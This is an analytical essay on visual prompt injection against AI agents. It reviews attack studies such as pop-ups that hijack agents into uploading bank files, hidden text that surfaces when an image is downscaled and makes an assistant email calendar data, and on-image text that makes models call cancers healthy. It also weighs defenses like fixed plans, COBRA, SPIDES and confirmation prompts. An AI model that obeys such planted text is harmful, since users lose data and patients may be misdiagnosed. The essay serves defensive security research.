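Visual prompt injection with ordinary text requires no gradients. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) modified two standard test environments by adding pop-ups designed to attract agents. The agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their task completion rate fell by 47%. People would usually recognize and ignore such pop-ups. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or marking them as advertisements, did not help.

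Clicking on a pop-up may be harmless, so *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines what the agent does afterward. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and a pop-up, message or email instructs it to do something else, such as find a file with bank details and upload it. Three language models judged from the agent's record whether it attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. Their majority verdict on completion agreed with human judgments 95% of the time.

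The table shows how often agents completed the malicious task, averaged over three runs. Computer-use agents can control the whole machine, while browser agents can control only a browser.

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messages | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
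| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The browser results are weak evidence about vision because the injected text was also in the page's code, which browser agents can read directly. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that doesn't take images, still carried out most of the malicious tasks on four of the five platforms. The computer-use agents work from screenshots, so their results, in the top two rows, are a better measure of visual prompt injection.

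Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's safeguards for the lower rates in those rows. Anthropic had trained its models to resist injected instructions and added a further layer of protection to its computer-use system. This is plausible, but the computer-use agents also faced different and often harder malicious tasks, and they had to read the instructions from the screen. With messages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent. (The messaging figures are rough, because only about 23 of the 306 cases involved messages.)

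Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier to hijack on the three websites than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognized the attack in about two-thirds of the Booking.com and BBC cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 16.7% of the Booking.com cases. In email, each model recognized fewer than 16% of the attacks.

Email may be harder to defend because an instruction there looks like part of the job. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user asked it only to summarize them. An attacker who can guess what people usually ask their agents to do therefore has a large advantage. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions lowered the rates for some combinations of model and website and raised them for others.

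#### Text that appears when a program shrinks the image

A person watching would notice the instructions in VPI-Bench. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how an attacker can hide readable text from someone who inspects the picture. The attack exploits the resizing step, which happens before the model receives the image.

To shrink a picture, a program computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones:

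y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

One common method of shrinking an image calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones, some of which count much more than others. An attacker can alter only the few pixels that count most. At full size the changes blend into a dark area, but in the small version the area changes color and letters stand out against it. The model then reads an instruction that isn't visible in the picture the user uploaded. The attacker needs to know which shrinking method the system uses, but doesn't need the model's weights. Trail of Bits worked out the method by submitting test patterns.

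In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The hidden text made the assistant send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The assistant didn't ask for confirmation because the Zapier connection approved every action by default. Trail of Bits also used hidden instructions successfully against Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture even though the model received a smaller version.

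Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on real products but reported no success rates, so the work doesn't show how reliable it was. Coding tools are an obvious target because they can run commands and often have access to private files. The company notes that earlier prompt injections against such tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had already let attackers steal data and run their own code. Those attacks exploited overly broad permissions and weak default settings, which an instruction hidden in an image could exploit just as well.

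### Words on medical images

A doctor may act on a model's interpretation of a medical image, even though the model itself doesn't click or buy anything. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks on four models, they added an instruction to describe the organ but call it healthy. They put the instruction in the typed prompt, the image itself or an image shown just before it. Some versions used tiny or low-contrast letters that a person could easily miss.

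| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues report attack success rates of 33% to 67% after subtracting ordinary misses, which is fairer than counting every error under attack as a success. But the figures combine typed and visual instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of the image. Low-contrast letters worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the Claude models. A prompt that stressed ethical behavior cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't significantly help the other three models.

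Some of the same researchers later tested surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about 100 clips, such as whether a needle or a polyp was visible. When misleading text stayed on the screen throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got 71% to 73% right.

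A closer test on bleeding added a false statement to the clips instead of a command. The words "No bleeding detected" on clips that showed bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. The opposite statement on clips without bleeding lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. These tests used only ten clips of each type, but the effect on Qwen is too large to be chance. Training a model to ignore commands in images might not prevent such errors, because the text contains no command and the model has to judge whether it is true.

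The researchers also had the models assess the blood's color, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models got these details wrong too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the injected text disrupts perception, not only the final answer. That is possible, but the models could just as well have accepted the label first and then written details to match it. Reasoning step by step improved Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

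These attacks require more access than uploading a product photo does. The attacker has to alter the images on their way from an outside clinic, in the hospital's network, or in the doctor's browser. An attacker with that much control could often change the model's answer directly or replace the scan. Injected text is most worrying where images arrive from outside, for example on a disc from another clinic, and the attacker has no other access to the hospital's systems.

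### Whether plain text is the easier attack

Written instructions take far less effort to produce than computed changes to pixels, and an attacker who can upload a product photo can usually write the product description too. In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, a sentence in the listing succeeded more often than any altered picture, and writing it required no gradients. In the surgical study, misleading text in the prompt was about as damaging as text on the video. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, typed instructions were also more effective on GPT-4o than instructions in an image.

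WebMirage seems to show the opposite, with success rates of 92% for the image and 5% to 10% for written instructions on the same tasks, but the comparison favors the image. Han and colleagues computed each image with full access to the model, while they adapted the text from a template for a different attack, designed to make agents type private data into the wrong form. They changed the template's instruction to ask for a click but did not search for wording that worked well on these models. A text attack with the same amount of tuning might have done much better.

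Computed images still have some advantages for an attacker. They contain no suspicious sentences for page-scanning software to find. WebSentinel, a detector of injected text, lowered WebMirage's success rate only from 91.9% to 86.5%. A system that assesses the risk of each action before the browser carries it out had no effect, presumably because clicking on a product looks normal. A seller can also blame odd pixels on a poor camera, but can't easily explain why a product description contains a command to an AI agent.

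Defenses that alter the image worked better, but they could also make the agents worse at ordinary tasks. JPEG compression lowered WebMirage's success rate to 75.2%. Strong random noise lowered it to 45.7%, but also cut the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%. Giving every element a random six-character label cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. However, the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks, so much of this drop occurred because they could hardly click anything correctly.

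Most attackers would use computed pixels only as a second choice. They make sense when the target runs on a known open model, when a filter blocks written instructions, or when the attacker wants a purchase that looks normal. Hiding text that becomes readable when the image is resized seems the more practical threat to commercial agents, because it requires neither the model's weights nor an attack that transfers from a surrogate model.

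### From demonstrations to real attacks

None of these studies documents a criminal attack on a real user. Han and colleagues visited real websites but swapped the picture inside their own browser, so no other visitor saw it. Cao and colleagues used imitation websites and invented personal data, and Clusmann and colleagues simulated their attacks. Trail of Bits came closest to real conditions by testing its attack on products that people were using.

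The success rates also answer a narrower question than how likely a user is to suffer harm. For one agent on one task,

P(harm) = P(agent sees the image) × P(model writes the attacker's command, if it does) × P(the system carries it out)

Most experiments measure the middle term, or the last two together, and set the first close to 1. Wu and colleagues started each task on the page that contained the altered content. Aichberger and colleagues assumed that the malicious post came first in the feed. Han and colleagues placed the attacker's product among the results the agent chose from. In practice, an attacker has to get agents to view the picture, and for computed images those agents must also run on a suitable model.

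An attack with a small chance of success can still matter if many people use agents. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if agents became as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeded once in a million cases could compromise hundreds of computers. An advertisement or a popular post can reach many agents at little extra cost, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones are vulnerable.

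The rates for particular products are also becoming outdated. The newest commercial model these experiments attacked in an agent was GPT-5, and that browser agent could read the injected text in the page's code. The tests don't show how often an agent built on GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 would obey an instruction it saw only on the screen. M-Attack-V2 still makes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 misdescribe pictures, so altered pictures could still mislead agents built on those models, even if developers have trained them to ignore injected commands.

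## Building agents that can tolerate deceptive images

Developers can't yet stop every deceptive image from fooling a model, so they also have to limit the damage when one succeeds. Even a low failure rate adds up over many images. If each hostile image succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and there are 100 images, this is about 63%. To keep it below 1% for the same 100 images, p would have to be about 0.01%.

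Only hostile images count toward n, and most pages contain none. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 prompt injections, or roughly one per 78,000 addresses. An agent that browsed at random would rarely encounter one, but attackers can put them in places that agents visit often.

### Retries and shared failures

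The formula overstates how much an attacker gains by trying again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

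The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of all situations are immune and attacks in the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts in one randomly chosen situation succeeds at least once only 43% of the time. Failures also cluster across users, because an image that fools one agent will probably fool many others that run on the same model.

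An attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who repeats the same attempt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a deceptive pop-up using feedback from the defense, with at most ten tries per page. With the detector SnapGuard as the defense, the attack's success rate against an agent that sees only screenshots rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. They measured the second figure in fresh runs, so the rewriting had raised p itself. The final pop-ups also worked on two other models without further changes.

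An agent's environment also strongly affects how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Limiting what the agent may do

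The simplest restriction is to give the agent less access from the start. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises people to run its browser agent logged out unless a task requires an account. If a logged-out agent is hijacked, it can't send email from the user's account or charge a saved card, but staying logged out also rules out the many tasks that need a login.

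Other restrictions take effect only when the agent reads something untrusted. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that a model handling someone's content have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that opened a stranger's picture would lose access to the user's calendar and email. This would have prevented the calendar theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

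*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into rules for a browser agent. Website operators mark which parts of a page they vouch for. On a shop page, for example, the agent sees the price but only a placeholder for a customer review. It can pass the hidden review to a separate model that has no tools, or ask to read it directly. If it reads the review directly, it then needs the user's approval for every click, page visit or form submission on any site where the user might have an account. Other rules keep private data from sites that don't have permission to receive it.

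The researchers tested SPIDES with five commercial models on 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output as soon as the model reads untrusted content. No attack succeeded. The agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. With two of the models, SPIDES completed more tasks than an unprotected agent, partly because hiding private data avoided some refusals by the providers' safety filters.

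The perfect score relies on a simulated user who recognizes every unsafe request and on website operators who label their pages correctly. SPIDES reads page code and does not process pictures. The same rule could cover deceptive photographs, because it applies whether a photograph contains an instruction or makes a sweatshirt look like trousers. But an agent that chose products by their photographs would then need approval for every purchase.

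### Fixing the plan in advance

A stricter design separates planning from looking. In CaMeL, a 2025 system for agents that use text-based tools, one model writes the whole plan as a program, based only on the user's request. A second model reads untrusted content and fills in values but can't add steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to agents that operate a computer by sight. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice. Roughly half of the steps never ran.

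This design blocks planted instructions. If a pop-up contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger and the plan has no step for sending files, the agent can't follow it.

The restriction makes the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently complete without the restriction, giving the system five attempts at each. On the first attempt, it completed only 28% of the tasks.

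A fixed plan also doesn't stop the agent from misidentifying a button or a product. The plan may contain the step "find the cookie notice and click its button", but the second model decides where that button is. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The advertisement contained no instructions, and the agent followed its plan exactly. The researchers call this branch steering. An altered product photograph could have the same effect. If the plan is to buy black trousers and the altered photograph makes the second model pick the wrong item, the agent would buy it without departing from the plan.

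*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan alone gives almost no protection against such attacks. Of 74 attacks, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against one with a fixed plan. The paper's system, COBRA, also sets limits for each branch of the plan before the agent sees any page. A click looks the same whether it opens a tab or transfers money, so COBRA compares the destination of the resulting web request, and where possible the values in it, with what that branch allows.

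COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full test and wrongly stopped four of 138 harmless runs. The perfect score against attacks is less surprising because the researchers built the test around COBRA's own components. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% under COBRA.

The more detailed checks require an approved list of the operations that a website offers. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In an older benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without these lists and none succeeded with them. COBRA also can't check a fact that never appears in a request. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, the system has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement might display a false one.

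### Asking the user to confirm

A user confirmation step is easy to add, and in principle it stops both planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI's browser agent is meant to ask before it buys something or sends an email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments.

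Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

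Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default, and a computer command is harder to judge than a picture of trousers. But other evidence also suggests that people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice their own lapses in checking an agent's work.

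Fewer and more informative prompts might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

Asking the user to confirm an action is useful against a deceptive image only if the user sees something that the image has not influenced. If the agent mistakes a sweatshirt for trousers and asks "Buy these trousers?", the question repeats the error. Showing the original photograph and the seller's product name would give the user a better chance of noticing it. Mascellino describes a similar problem with an invoice email, in which hidden text told an AI assistant to add an urgent request to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who relied on the assistant's summary might approve the payment without seeing the hidden text.

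### Checking against a second source

A second model helps only to the extent that different images fool it. The chance that an image fools both models is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(A) is the chance that it fools the first model and P(B | A) is the chance that it then also fools the second. Suppose that 10% of hostile images fool each model. If the errors are independent, only 1% fool both. If 80% of the images that fool the first model also fool the second, 8% get through, and the second model has prevented just a fifth of the errors. Since the best misdescription attacks transfer to most commercial models, the second case is probably more realistic for computed images.

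Foerster and colleagues had a second model check what the first reported about the screen. An advertising banner with computed pixel changes fooled both models, even when the check was strict enough to cause many false alarms. The extra checks raised token use to 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

A source that the attacker can't influence offers better protection. Seip and colleagues' proposed system, SA-CUA, hides every part of the screen that it can't attribute to the site's operator and blocks clicks there. If a task requires a value from a hidden area, the agent must first verify it elsewhere. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints colored text, and a forum post recommends "termcolor". The system works out the expected answer from trusted sources without looking at the post, and a simple program compares that answer with the post's recommendation. Persuasive text in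 the post has no effect because no model judges it.

The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B. Each attack replaced a value the agent needed, such as an email address, with a similar one. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Measure | Ordinary agent | Fixed plan | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
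| Computer tasks completed without attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks completed without attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The fixed plan's zero attack success rate is weak evidence of security because an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker few opportunities. Under attack, SA-CUA did almost as well as the ordinary agent, but it lost nearly half of its usefulness on tasks without attacks. It hid more than half of the trusted screen elements along with the untrusted ones. With another model, it used 4.2 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, even after caching.

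Some facts have no independent source. Seip and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to buy a laptop that meets some condition, when the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does. Product photographs often pose the same problem.

### Screenshots and page code

Page code can serve as a second source because altered pixels can't change a product name stored as text, but the code can also contain text that people never see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the text that software extracts from the PDF also included a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

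Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. They ignored other hidden requests, including one to identify themselves. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the experiment. It does show that hidden text can add to an agent's work without looking like an attack. A screenshot would have left out the sixth problem. Attackers already hide text this way. Barracuda found phishing emails with instructions in invisible text and in comments in the email's code. The company recommends removing such content before a model reads the message.

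Another weakness of screenshots is that they don't show where a button leads. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, and put the harmful address only in the page code. They compared two agents built on the same small model, one that received only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful final step, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake login form. Averaged over the defenses tested, the adapted attacks succeeded in 91.9% of runs against the screenshot-only agent and 92.0% against the agent that also received the list.

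The list didn't help, but it gave only the role and label of each element, so the second agent also lacked the address that would have exposed the attack. An ordinary program could read the address from the code and block unfamiliar destinations without relying on a model to judge the pop-up.

Comparing a screenshot with the page's code works best if the attacker controls only one of them. Foerster and colleagues' comparison detected the fake cookie notice in simple image advertisements, where the page code labeled the frame as an advertisement. It missed the notice in HTML5 advertisements, where the code also presented it as a cookie notice.

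### Whether better models will be enough

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses before criminals do. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

David C gave a more fundamental reason for doubt earlier that month. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a reliable fix because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model just predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between the two. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, and he advises against using language models where an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

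Those who expect better models to solve the problem can point to rapid progress. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of its own automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 7.6% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. In a small outside test by Seip and colleagues, Opus 5 also resisted all ten hard attacks and completed all ten tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails from lookalike addresses.

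Attacks could still succeed even though none did in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks would succeed. Attackers will also adapt to the new model.

These tests measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, but a model that ignores all of them can still buy the wrong product because it misreads a photograph. Even if better models learn to ignore every planted instruction, agents will still need limits on what they can spend and where they can send data.
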